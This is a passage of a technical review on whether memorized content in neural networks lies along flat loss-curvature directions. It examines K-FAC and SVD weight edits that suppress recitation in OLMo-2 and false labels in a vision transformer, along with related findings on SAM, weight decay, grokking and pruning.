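A language model reciting a passage is probably also more certain than usual. On ordinary held-out text, OLMo-2 7B had a perplexity of 19.04, so it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 5%. Recited tokens probably have much higher probabilities, so they may have less Fisher curvature than ordinary text. The studies that Merullo and colleagues cite for sharpness around individual memorized examples don't settle this. Two of them, by Garg and colleagues and by Ravikumar and colleagues, measured input curvature. The other two, by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber and by Foret and colleagues,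 concern sharpness in weight space but didn't measure it around individual memorized examples.

If memorized examples are saturated, the first premise fails, but the conclusion holds by a wider margin. Suppose the network in the 1,000-example calculation is a two-class classifier, so each squared gradient is multiplied by p(1 − p), and it assigns 99% probability to the memorized labels and 50% to the others. The curvature is then 9 × 0.0099, or about 0.09, on a memorized example and 0.25 on an ordinary one. In the average, the private directions are about 2,500 times flatter than the shared direction, up from 100 times.

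Saturation can also work against the conclusion. An image classifier may be certain about typical images, which it fitted early, and less certain about mislabeled ones. If it assigns 99.9% probability to the ordinary labels and 90% to the memorized ones, the average curvature is 0.00090 along the shared direction and 0.00081 along each private one. These values are nearly equal, even though 900 examples use the shared direction and only one uses each private direction.

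Merullo and colleagues support the first premise with the intuition that exact memorization is brittle, so changing the input or the relevant weights will make the loss spike. The loss can spike even where curvature is low. For example, if a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the loss is 0.01. A weight change that lowers this probability to 1% raises the loss to 4.6. Estimating the new loss from the slope and curvature at the starting point gives only about 0.5, assuming that the outputs change linearly. Removing a direction from a weight matrix can be a change of this size, so it may destroy a memorized prediction whose curvature is close to zero.

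### Flat directions that have nothing to do with memorization

Flatness alone doesn't show that a direction is private, even if every private direction is flat. Most directions in a large network are flat because no example uses them. With ten classes, each image contributes at most nine nonzero eigenvalues to the Gauss-Newton matrix, so 50,000 training images contribute at most 450,000. VGG11 has 28 million weights, so the Gauss-Newton curvature must be exactly zero in at least 98% of its dimensions, regardless of what the network has memorized.

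Low but nonzero curvature is also ambiguous. The table extends the 1,000-example calculation to other kinds of direction, again with half the squared error as the loss.

| Direction | Examples that use it | Length of each gradient | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common mechanism | 900 | 1 | 0.9 |
| One memorized example | 1 | 3 | 0.009 |
| Rarely needed skill | 9 | 1 | 0.009 |
| Weak feature of every example | 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.009 |
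| Unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direction for a general skill can be as flat as those for memorized examples if few examples in the sample use the skill. The direction for a feature that every example uses can also be this flat if the feature's effect is weak. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* analyzes this in a linear model with r useful features and d noise features of variance 1, trained on n examples. A useful feature's direction merges with the noise directions unless the feature's variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)). With 250 noise features and n − r = 1,000, the threshold is 1.5, so removing the flattest directions also removes any useful feature with a variance below 1.5.

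Merullo and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. They say that flat directions are only potentially sharp for a few examples, and that uncommon directions could contain precise, sophisticated structure rather than memorized content. The average curvature can't distinguish these cases, since three rows of the table have the same value. Distinguishing them requires measuring the contributions of individual examples, or removing the directions and checking which abilities the network loses.

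## How a memorizing network can be sharper overall and flat along its memorized directions

An earlier view, which compares networks with one another or examples with one another, associates memorized examples with sharp curvature and generalization with flat regions of the loss. Merullo and colleagues call their finding an "inversion" of this view, but they compare directions within a single network. A network can become sharper by memorizing even if all the added curvature lies in directions that remain among its flattest.

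### Adding memorized examples

The 1,000-example calculation from the previous section shows how a memorizing network can be sharper overall and still flat along its memorized directions. Suppose all 1,000 examples in a clean network have a gradient of length 1 along one shared direction. In the memorizing network, 900 examples do, and each of the 100 memorized examples has a gradient of length 3 along a private direction.

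| Curvature of the average loss | Clean network | Network with 100 memorized examples |
|---|---|---|
| Along the shared direction | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Along each private direction | 0 | 0.009 |
| Top eigenvalue | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Trace | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The memorizing network is 80% sharper when measured by the trace but 10% flatter when measured by the top eigenvalue. The increase in the trace comes entirely from the private directions.

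This comparison depends on the gradient lengths. If the private gradients also had length 1, the two traces would be equal, and if they were shorter, for instance because of saturation, the memorizing network would be flatter by both measures. Memorization might also lengthen the gradients on the ordinary examples, perhaps because the network needs larger weights. If these gradients were 20% longer, the top eigenvalue would be about 1.3 and the trace about 2.2, making the memorizing network sharper by both measures. The curvature along each private direction would still be 0.009.

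### Two networks with the same trace

In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) constructs a memorizing network and a generalizing one whose Hessians have the same trace. An input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and its target y is the product of the first two. Both networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units with biases and fit the training data exactly. The loss is half the squared error.

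The memorizing network has one hidden unit for each training example xᵢ. The unit's incoming weights are rxᵢ, its bias is −r(d − 1) and its outgoing weight is yᵢ/r, where r is a positive scale. On xᵢ, the unit's total input is rd − r(d − 1) = r, so the network outputs yᵢ. Any other input differs from xᵢ in at least one coordinate, which lowers this total by at least 2r and leaves the unit inactive. The network therefore outputs 0 on every input outside its training set.

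The generalizing network uses only the first C coordinates and has one unit for each of their 2^C possible patterns. With C = 2, it has four units and gives the right answer on every possible input.

In both networks, exactly one unit is active on each training example, and the output's gradient has squared length r² + (d + 1)/r². The trace is the average of these squared lengths, so both networks have the same trace, which is 22 when d = 20 and r = 1. Harwani concludes that trace flatness can't distinguish memorizing from generalizing networks.

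The size of the weights can distinguish the memorizing network from the generalizing one. With 400 training examples, the squared length of the weight vector is 152,800 in the memorizing network and 16 in the generalizing one, so weight decay favors the generalizing network. In general, weight decay favors generalizing only if there are enough training examples. For example, a generalizing network that uses ten coordinates has 1,024 units, and its weights are smaller than the memorizing network's only if there are at least 247 examples.

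The traces are equal, but the spectra are very different. No two examples share a unit in the memorizing network, so their gradients are at right angles. Harwani shows that this network's Hessian has n equal nonzero eigenvalues, which here means 400 eigenvalues of 22/400 = 0.055.

We can calculate the generalizing network's spectrum, which he doesn't give, from his gradients. Suppose each of the four patterns occurs in 100 examples, and the other 18 coordinates average zero and are uncorrelated within each pattern. Examples with the same pattern then share the part of the gradient that comes from the outgoing weight, the bias and the weights on the first two coordinates. This part has squared length 4, and the other 18 coordinates each add 1 to the gradient's squared length. Each unit is active on a quarter of the data, so the averaged Hessian has four eigenvalues of 4/4 = 1 and 72 eigenvalues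 of 1/4. With random inputs, the eigenvalues would scatter around these values.

| | Memorizing network | Generalizing network |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue for each single example | 22 | 22 |
| Trace of the averaged Hessian | 22 | 22 |
| Nonzero eigenvalues of the averaged Hessian | 400 of 0.055 | 4 of 1 and 72 of 0.25 |
| Squared length of the weights | 152,800 | 16 |

The memorizing network is 18 times flatter than the generalizing one, as measured by the top eigenvalue. The loss on a single example is equally sharp in both, so per-example curvature doesn't identify memorization here either. The spectra differ only because about 100 examples share each unit in the generalizing network.

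The equal traces also depend on using the same r in both networks. Changing r rescales the network in the way Dinh and colleagues described, without changing its function. Raising r from 1 to 2.1 lowers the trace from 22 to 9.2, so when a memorizing and a generalizing network have different scales, either one can have the larger trace.

The generalizing construction comes from *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025), which counts an example as memorized if it activates a hidden unit of its own. By this definition, every memorized example has private directions. The constructions therefore illustrate how averaging affects private directions, but they can't show that memorization in trained networks uses them. The paper also states that a two-layer ReLU network memorizes all its examples if and only if the per-example Hessians don't overlap. The "if" part can fail,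 because two examples can share a unit and still have orthogonal gradients.

### Flat networks that don't generalize

Harwani tested the roles of flatness and weight size using grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly generalizes. He trained transformers with one or two layers to add two numbers modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the number pairs for training. He compared training with SAM, weight decay, both or neither, with five random seeds per setting and nine values of the SAM radius ρ.

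None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalized, while 99% of the 200 runs with weight decay did, whether or not they also used SAM. The table shows averages over seeds for the one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97.

| Training | Runs that generalized | Held-out accuracy | Top eigenvalue at the end | Epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 5 | 26% | 0.0017 | – |
| SAM, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 34% | 0.00001 | – |
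| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.16 | 11,169 |
| Weight decay and SAM, ρ = 1 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.73 | 2,798 |

So a very flat network can fail to generalize while a much sharper one succeeds. Harwani takes this as evidence against the claim, made in a 2025 paper by Han and colleagues, that grokking requires flatness.

Some of the flatness probably comes from saturation, because without weight decay the weights can keep growing and the predictions can become nearly certain. Harwani makes this objection to the relative flatness measure that Han and colleagues used, but it also applies to his top eigenvalues. The networks without weight decay also did more than memorize. With SAM alone, they got between 28% and 45% of held-out sums right, compared with about 1% for guessing.

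Adding SAM to weight decay made the transition take fewer epochs. The best speedups were 4.0 and 3.4 times for the one-layer networks and 1.6 and 2.0 times for the two-layer ones. Because SAM computes two gradients per step, a fourfold speedup in epochs saves only about half the computation. Harwani also found speedups on image and text classification, but did not isolate the effect of weight decay there.

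His explanation uses the stability of minima. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the top eigenvalue is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In a simplified model, SAM effectively replaces each eigenvalue λ with λ(1 + γλ), where γ grows with ρ. If η and γ are both 1, gradient descent is stable up to an eigenvalue of 2, but SAM only up to 1. A memorizing network whose top eigenvalue is between 1 and 2 would therefore stay at its minimum under gradient descent but leave it under SAM.

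Weight decay can bring the network into this range by shrinking r, which raises the curvature when r is small. In the 400-example memorizing network, the weights are smallest at r ≈ 0.23, where the top eigenvalue is about 1.02.

This explains why training with SAM might leave a memorizing minimum, but not why it should end at a generalizing one. At the same r, the generalizing network has a higher top eigenvalue, so it would be unstable as well. SAM could also move to a memorizing network with a larger r, which computes the same function and is flatter. The measurements also don't show that flatness caused the speedup. The one-layer networks trained with both methods mostly ended up sharper than those trained with weight decay alone, and Harwani measured the top eigenvalue at the end of training rather than during the transition.

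### Does SAM reduce memorization?

Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, found that SAM, which flattens networks, increased memorization. If memorization makes networks sharper, we might expect SAM to reduce it. They compared SAM with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Sharp, an optimizer they designed to find sharp minima. They ran membership inference attacks, which use a network's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training set. The table shows the CIFAR-100 results for an attack based on the network's confidence, where chance is 50%.

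| Optimizer | Trace of the Hessian | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1,557 | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| SGD | 308 | 80.3% | 77.2% |
| SAM | 84 | 81.6% | 79.1% |

The flattest network was the most accurate and the most vulnerable to attack. With few exceptions, attacks were also more accurate against networks trained with SAM than against those trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, two sets of purchase and hospital records, and eye scans.

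An attack's success also depends on how the network treats examples it has never seen, so it doesn't necessarily mean more memorization. Kim and colleagues therefore also estimated leave-one-out scores for SAM on CIFAR-100. Fewer examples had scores near zero than with SGD, and more had scores in the middle of the range. The images that SAM memorized more included close-ups of tigers' heads and tigers in water, which are unusual but correctly labeled. However, the SGD scores came from Feldman and Zhang's published results, so other differences in training may have contributed to the difference.

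Kim and colleagues explain the attack results with a linear model, in which they represent SAM as an extra penalty on weights along directions of high average curvature. Suppose a training example has a target of 1 and two features, both equal to 1. One feature is common, with an average squared value of 1 across the data, and the other is rare, with an average of 0.01. The smallest weights that fit the example are 0.5 on each feature. Adding a curvature penalty as strong as the penalty on weight size changes them to 0.34 on the common feature and 0.66 on the rare one.

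The penalty makes the model rely more on a direction that is flat in the average loss. This would explain how a method that favors flatness could increase memorization of unusual examples. But a linear model's Hessian doesn't depend on its weights, so the calculation assumes how SAM behaves rather than deriving it.

Chang and Khanna reach a different conclusion, although Khanna is an author of both papers. They argue that SAM disfavors solutions that depend on single examples, because curvature that comes from only one example makes training unstable. A direction can be flat in the average loss and still be too sharp for stable training on small batches. In the 400-example memorizing network, for example, the curvature along a private direction is 0.055 in the average loss but 22 in a batch that contains only the memorized example.

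For a given top eigenvalue of the averaged Hessian, their condition for instability is easier to meet when the examples' Hessians overlap less. If we instead fix the curvature c on each example, a private direction is at least as stable as one that every example uses. With batches of B examples, the private direction is stable if η is below 2B/c, while the shared direction is stable only if η is below 2/c.

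The experiment also seems to conflict with the theory. Chang and Khanna predict that SAM favors solutions with high coherence, their measure of how much the examples' Hessians overlap, but in a small ReLU network, SAM with ρ = 0.1 lowered coherence from 134 to 66. SAM also reduced the number of dimensions that the network's features mainly occupied, from 6.2 to 5.6, which Chang and Khanna interpret as a sign of simpler solutions.

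A 2023 proof by Chen and colleagues also suggests that SAM reduces memorization. According to *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025), they showed that the amount of noise a network memorizes stays bounded under SAM, whereas the bound for SGD grows with the logarithm of the input's dimension. Both findings could be right if SAM memorizes less noise and more unusual but informative examples. Kim and colleagues favor this reading because noisy examples tend to have the highest memorization scores, and the increase under SAM wasn't concentrated at those scores.

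### Which published claims conflict

The table lists the main claims by comparison and curvature measure. Unless otherwise noted, curvature means the curvature of the average loss with respect to the weights.

| Work | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | Networks with random or true labels | Largest rise in loss nearby | Random labels sharper in larger cases, flatter in smaller ones |
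| Mason-Williams and colleagues | Networks with random or true labels | Relative flatness (last layer) | Random labels 40% sharper |
| Mason-Williams and colleagues | Networks with or without regularization | Relative flatness (last layer) | Regularized networks often sharper and more accurate |
| Kim and colleagues | Networks trained with SAM or SGD | Trace | SAM flatter, with more memorization |
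| Harwani, theorem | Memorizing and generalizing constructions | Trace | Equal at the same scale |
| Harwani, experiments | Networks trained with SAM or weight decay | Top eigenvalue | SAM alone flatter, without generalizing |
| Garg and colleagues | Examples in one network | Input curvature of each example's loss, averaged over training | Memorized examples sharper |
| Merullo and colleagues | Directions in one weight matrix | Approximate Fisher eigenvalues | Memorized content in flatter directions |
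| *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* | Directions in one layer | Exact Fisher eigenvalues | Memorized noise images depend more on flatter directions in the first layer |

Only the results in the last two rows rank directions within a network, so none of the others directly contradicts them. Garg and colleagues' result is also compatible with them, because averaging over examples can flatten a direction that is sharp for one example.

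The studies that compare whole networks conflict in places. Neyshabur and colleagues found opposite results in their larger and smaller cases. Kim and colleagues' result contradicts the idea that a flatter network memorizes less, but not the narrower claim that random labels raise sharpness, because they changed the optimizer and not the labels. They also disagree with Chang and Khanna about whether SAM increases memorization, unless the two papers concern different kinds of memorized example. Mason-Williams and colleagues often found SAM networks sharper, while Kim and colleagues found them flatter. Both can be right, because relative flatness covers only the last layer and accounts for the size of its weights.

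Claims that random labels raise the top eigenvalue are the hardest to reconcile with flat memorized directions. In the 1,000-example network, a single memorized example is very unlikely to produce the steepest direction, so a higher top eigenvalue would almost certainly come from a direction that many examples use. The memorized directions could still be flat if the eigenvalue rose because the gradients on ordinary examples became longer. But if it rose because the memorized examples share a steep direction of their own, that would contradict Merullo and colleagues' premise that each memorized example uses different directions.

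In an intermediate case, each memorized gradient of length 3 has a component of 1 along the shared direction and 2.83 along a private one. The top eigenvalue is just above 1.0, almost the same as in the clean network, and the trace is still 1.8. Removing the private directions might erase the memorized outputs even though the memorized examples also contribute to the steepest direction. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to measure how much of the curvature along the top eigenvector comes from memorized examples.

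A network trained entirely on random labels can't be used to test whether loss curvature is lower along memorized directions than along those used by general mechanisms, because it has no general mechanisms. The comparison requires a network that has learned from both clean and random labels, like the vision transformer that Merullo and colleagues trained with 10% of its labels randomized.

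## Removing low-curvature directions from language and vision models

Merullo and colleagues tested their account by deleting the flattest directions from trained models. After the edit, the language model OLMo-2 7B recited 3.4% of a set of memorized passages, down from 99.9%, and a vision transformer stopped giving most mislabeled images their false labels. Both models kept most of their general ability. The results show that recitation depended on the deleted directions, but they are weaker evidence that memorization has a special connection with flatness, because other methods of removing parts of a model also suppress recitation.

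### The edit

A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token separately. Merullo and colleagues edited only MLP layers, one weight matrix W at a time:

1. Run the model on a sample of data. For each token, record the vector a of activations entering the matrix and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the matrix's output.
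2. Average aaᵀ to get the activation matrix A, and ggᵀ to get the gradient matrix G. K-FAC combines the two into an approximate Fisher matrix, on the assumption that activations and gradients are independent.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Each pair, uᵢ from G and vⱼ from A, defines a direction uᵢvⱼᵀ in the space of the weights. Its approximate curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues, λᵢμⱼ.
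4. Write W as a sum of components Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where the coefficient Cᵢⱼ is uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
5. Rank the components by λᵢμⱼ and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, the curvature mass. Set the other coefficients to zero and convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

Suppose G has eigenvalues 5 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 4 and 1. The four components have curvatures of 20, 5, 4 and 1, which add up to 30. A threshold of 60% keeps only the first component, and a threshold of 75% keeps the first two.

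Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32 layers in OLMo-2 7B and kept 60% of the curvature mass. In each layer they edited the gate and up matrices, which expand a token's activations before a third matrix compresses them. The six matrices have about 45 million components each and together hold under 4% of the model's weights. In the vision transformer ViT-Base, they edited both MLP matrices in the first and last of its 12 layers and kept 75% of the curvature mass.

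The edit ranks components by curvature alone, regardless of the size of their coefficients. As with a single weight, deleting a component raises the average loss by about half its curvature times its coefficient squared. Deleting a component with curvature 4 and coefficient 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.02, while deleting one with curvature 1 and coefficient 1 raises it by about 0.5, yet the edit deletes the second one first because its curvature is lower. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an outside project to reproduce the edit, proposes multiplying the curvature by the squared coefficient before ranking. This should do less damage to the average loss, but it won't necessarily remove more memorized content.

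### Which directions memorized text activates

Merullo and colleagues also compared how strongly memorized and ordinary text activate low- and high-curvature components. At layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, memorized text activated the flattest half of the components 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the 10% with the highest curvature 26% more strongly.

This is only an indirect test of curvature. For an input x, the component uᵢvⱼᵀ produces the vector (vⱼ·x)uᵢ, whose length is |vⱼ·x|, so the strength of activation depends only on the eigenvectors of the activation matrix A, not on the gradient side of the curvature. The result means that memorized text tends to produce activations along directions where activations are usually small. Unusual text might do the same even if the model hadn't memorized it, and many of the memorized passages are unusual. The paper's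 random examples of them include tables of HTML tags, runs of numbers and a Swedish university's postal address.

The separation also depends on the weight decay used in training. Merullo and colleagues trained vision transformers that differed only in weight decay, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.6. The contrast between the top of the spectrum and the rest tended to grow with weight decay, with a big jump near the standard value of 0.3.

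### Recitation after the edit

To find memorized text, Merullo and colleagues took 112-token windows from Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. They counted a window as memorized if, after the first 64 tokens, the model's top prediction was correct at each of the remaining 48. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,000 passages, and used half to choose the edit's settings and half to test it. (Goodfire, the company behind the research, instead says in its explainer, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, that both methods had been trained on the test passages.) A second test set contained 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens the model could complete.

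They compared the edit with two others, BalancedSubnet and singular-value truncation (SVD). BalancedSubnet comes from *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024), where it outperformed the other unlearning methods tested. It learns which individual weights to switch off by training to raise the loss on known memorized passages while keeping it low on other text. SVD breaks a weight matrix into components and deletes those that stretch their inputs least. It uses no gradients and needs data only to choose its settings.

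The table gives the share of passages each model recited. A loose match allows edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) to a quarter of the tokens.

| Model | Edit | Dolma, exact | Dolma, loose | Quotations, exact | Quotations, loose | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 19.04 |
| 7B | K-FAC | 3.4% | 8.8% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.84 |
| 7B | SVD | 3.0% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.49 |
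| 7B | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 11.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.59 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 23.19 |
| 1B | K-FAC | 2.8% | 7.2% | 27.7% | 39.9% | 26.53 |
| 1B | SVD | 3.2% | 6.3% | 39.6% | 48.5% | 26.94 |
| 1B | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 5.0% | 57.0% | 66.0% | 25.41 |

On the 7B model, the K-FAC edit raised perplexity on held-out text by 20%, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 5.3% to 4.4%. On benchmarks, the edited model achieved 95–106% of its original performance in logical reasoning, but only 74–86% in recalling facts without a source text and 66–74% in mathematics. The drop in mathematics was apparently due to arithmetic errors.

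BalancedSubnet suppressed the Dolma passages about as well as the other methods but left most of the quotations intact. Part of this gap comes from length, since a 48-token passage offers six times as many chances for a mistake as an eight-token one. But BalancedSubnet also disrupted Dolma text much more thoroughly, with an average edit distance from the original of 86% of the passage length, compared with 18% on the quotations. Many of its Dolma continuations were just the word "measure" repeated, whereas the K-FAC and SVD edits usually produced readable alternatives.

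On ordinary text, BalancedSubnet changed the model's next-token rankings less than the other two edits did. Merullo and colleagues scored how well each edited model preserved the original ranking of its ten most likely next tokens, with 1 meaning no change. BalancedSubnet scored 0.97 on the 7B model, and K-FAC and SVD both scored 0.91.

None of the edits fully erased the memorized text. When Merullo and colleagues varied the position of the prompt, a stress test from earlier unlearning research, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens for the model edited with K-FAC and from 4.6 to 9.8 for the one edited with BalancedSubnet. They do not claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect some to resurface if the model is trained further.

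### False labels in the vision transformer

For the vision transformer trained with 10% random labels, the first two columns of results below cover the mislabeled training images, and the last covers new images.

| Edit | Gives the false label | Gives the true label | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

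After the K-FAC edit, the model gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabeled images, close to its 71.7% accuracy on images it had never seen. Validation accuracy also rose, whereas an edit that merely damaged the model would be expected to lower it. Goodfire suggests that the edit removed overfitted structure and so acted as a form of regularization. The model still gave 3.5% of the mislabeled images their false label, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes, so some memorization remained.

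These results support Merullo and colleagues' account better than the language results do. The model could only have learned the random labels by memorizing them, and comparing its predictions with the true labels shows whether it still recognizes the images. The edited model recovered true labels, which suggests that the network stored the random labels separately from its general knowledge of what the images show, and that the edit removed mostly the random labels.

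### Is the curvature basis necessary?

SVD did about as well as K-FAC on the 7B model. The model still recalled 16.1% of quotations exactly after K-FAC editing and 17.5% after SVD, a difference of about seven quotations out of 512, which is within sampling error. With SVD, it had slightly lower perplexity and recited slightly fewer Dolma passages. Computing curvature seems to have little benefit for suppressing recitation in this model.

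K-FAC's advantage over SVD is clearer on the 1B model and the vision transformer than on the 7B model. On the 1B model, K-FAC left 27.7% of the quotations intact, while SVD left 39.6%, or nearly 80 more quotations. K-FAC also had slightly lower perplexity. In the vision transformer, the two edits left the same share of false labels, but K-FAC recovered more true labels and gave higher validation accuracy. The vision transformer comparison is also fairer than the one on the 7B model because both edits changed the same two layers. On the 7B model, the best SVD settings changed all three MLP matrices in layer 21, while K-FAC changed two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

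SVD and K-FAC may also delete many of the same components. Merullo and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that the input directions that W stretches most are also the directions in which activations are largest, the top eigenvectors of A. If so, the two methods overlap, and SVD's success is compatible with their account.

However, singular values can be a poor guide to a direction's importance in other parts of a model. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) studied the matrix that turns a model's final activations into token scores. It deleted 20% of the matrix's singular directions, choosing either those with the smallest singular values or those whose removal should raise the loss least according to a Fisher-based estimate. Choosing by singular value raised the loss by 0.28 to 1.42 nats more, making perplexity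 1.3 to 4.1 times as high as with the other method. The two sets overlapped by at most 27%. MLP matrices may behave differently, and the Fisher-based estimate also accounts for the size of each component, which Merullo and colleagues' ranking does not.

A different use of the K-FAC basis gives some support to the idea that low-curvature directions can control specific memories. In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a model to learn or forget something while confining every weight change to these directions. Under the K-FAC approximation, a change of size d to one matrix raises the loss on general text by at most ½κd², where κ is the largest curvature among the allowed directions. On the unlearning benchmark MUSE, the method substantially reduced memorization of the targeted text while keeping most of the performance of a model retrained without that text.

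So changes to flat directions are enough to suppress particular passages. But Xiao and colleagues use the targeted text to find the right change, and there are so many flat directions that such a change may exist wherever the text is stored. Merullo and colleagues' edit is a more direct test of where text is stored, because it deletes what is already there without optimizing against any particular passage.

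### The fragility of exact recall

A model recites a 48-token passage exactly only if it gets every token right. If an edit left each token correct with probability 93.2%, independently of the others, the model would recite only 0.932⁴⁸, or about 3.4%, of the passages exactly. The observed fall from 99.9% to 3.4% could therefore come from an edit that changes only about one recited token in 15.

The loose-match scores seem to resolve this objection. A loose match allows up to 12 edits in a 48-token passage. If the edited model made isolated mistakes on one token in 15, it would make about three per passage, and nearly every passage would still be a loose match. Only 8.8% of passages were loose matches, and the average edit distance was 70% of the passage length.

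But mistakes in generated text are rarely isolated, because the model continues from its own output. After one wrong token, it may never return to the original passage. Suppose each token has a 6.8% chance of being the first mistake, and nothing after that mistake matches the original. Then 7.9% of passages would pass the loose test, and the average edit distance would be 72% of the length. Merullo and colleagues measured similar values, so the loose scores can't rule out the fragility explanation.

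This model of the errors is too simple, since it predicts about 13 correct tokens before the first mistake, but the average in the stress test was 6.6. If the stress test used similar passages, the first mistake comes earlier in most of them than a constant error rate would suggest, while the edit has little effect on a few.

Compounding errors are a weaker explanation for the quotations. Each quotation has only eight tokens to get right, so 57% of the quotations would survive at the per-token error rate implied by the Dolma result. Only 16.1% did, which implies an error at about one token in five. Although a larger share of quotations than Dolma passages survived, the edit disrupted the quotations about three times as often per token. A small amount of general damage seems unlikely to cause this, because models usually predict memorized tokens by a wide margin.

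In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) measured this margin as the difference between the scores of the two most likely tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, another language model, it averaged 8.79 on memorized passages and 2.01 on other text. A margin of 8.79 makes the top token about 6,600 times as likely as the second. Memorized tokens should therefore withstand more disturbance than ordinary ones, if the disturbance affects both equally.

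The same study found that removing certain attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, affects memorized passages much more than other text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose the heads without using curvature, by looking for ones that a model could lose without performing worse on a sample of WikiText, a standard benchmark. In Pythia-2.8B, removing these heads reduced the margin on memorized passages from 8.79 to 3.60, while the margin on other text barely changed, from 2.01 to 1.86. The table shows how many memorized passages each model could still reproduce when given 32 tokens and tested on the next 32.

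| Model | Heads removed | Passages recited before | After | WikiText perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 | 10.08 | 9.16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 7.56 | 7.32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 6.90 | 6.73 |

Removing the same number of heads at random reduced recitation by similar amounts but severely damaged the models' general ability. GPT-2-XL recited only 330 passages, and its perplexity rose to 146.82. The low perplexities after careful pruning somewhat overstate how well the models kept their general ability, because the heads were chosen using other text from the same benchmark.

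Cruder changes to a model's weights have similar effects. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which adds small rounding errors. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports that verbatim extraction fell faster than perplexity rose at every model size and level of precision tested. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) found that deleting more weights reduced memorization further but raised perplexity, and that perplexity rose less when only deeper layers were pruned. Errors compound in exact recall but not in perplexity, so a faster fall in extraction doesn't by itself mean that these changes target memorized content.

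Together, these studies suggest that recitation is easy to disrupt without much harm to other abilities, and that an edit can do this without using curvature. One control for the K-FAC edit would be to delete random components from the same matrices until perplexity rose to 22.84, then count the passages the model could still recite. If it could recite many more than after the K-FAC edit, that would be good evidence that flat directions matter especially for memorization. Merullo and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include this control, only BalancedSubnet and SVD.

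This objection mostly doesn't apply to the vision results. An image label is a single prediction, so errors can't compound. General damage would also tend to replace false labels with other wrong ones, whereas the edited model mostly gave the true label. However, SVD recovered 58.9% of the true labels, so this result doesn't depend entirely on the curvature basis.

### Choice of layers and attempts at replication

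The K-FAC edit doesn't require training on memorized passages, but Merullo and colleagues used half of their memorized Dolma passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to delete. They tried thresholds from 60% to 90% and combinations of up to three layers. This search doesn't invalidate the measured effect, because they tested the edit on the other half of the passages and on quotations not used in the search.

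Choosing layers by search limits what the results show about the rest of the network. The search chose layers 23 to 25 because deleting flat directions there suppressed recitation with little other damage, and in the vision transformer, editing only the earliest and latest layers worked best. Goodfire's conclusion that memorization has "a recognizable signature, independent of where in the model it occurs" goes further than edits to a few selected layers can establish.

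Independent replication of the language results is at an early stage. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, by omrifahn, provides code for repeating the experiment on the 1B model, but lists the original numbers as targets and gives no new results. According to the instructions, the original paper doesn't specify which layers were edited in that model, so they use layers 11 to 13, a guess scaled from the 7B settings. They also load a model from the first OLMo generation instead of OLMo-2, so even a successful run wouldn't be an exact replication. The closest independent follow-up is *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, which applies a similar edit to small networks using exact Fisher matrices.

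## Tests with exact curvature, and the choice of data to average over

Merullo and colleagues ranked directions with the K-FAC approximation, so their edits can't show whether exact curvature would give the same result. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) computed exact Fisher matrices for the layers of a small image classifier. Deleting the flat directions of the classifier's first layer removed most of its memory for noise images and left its accuracy on photographs nearly intact. With false labels, the result depended on which images the Fisher matrices were averaged over.

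### Keeping only the steepest directions of a layer

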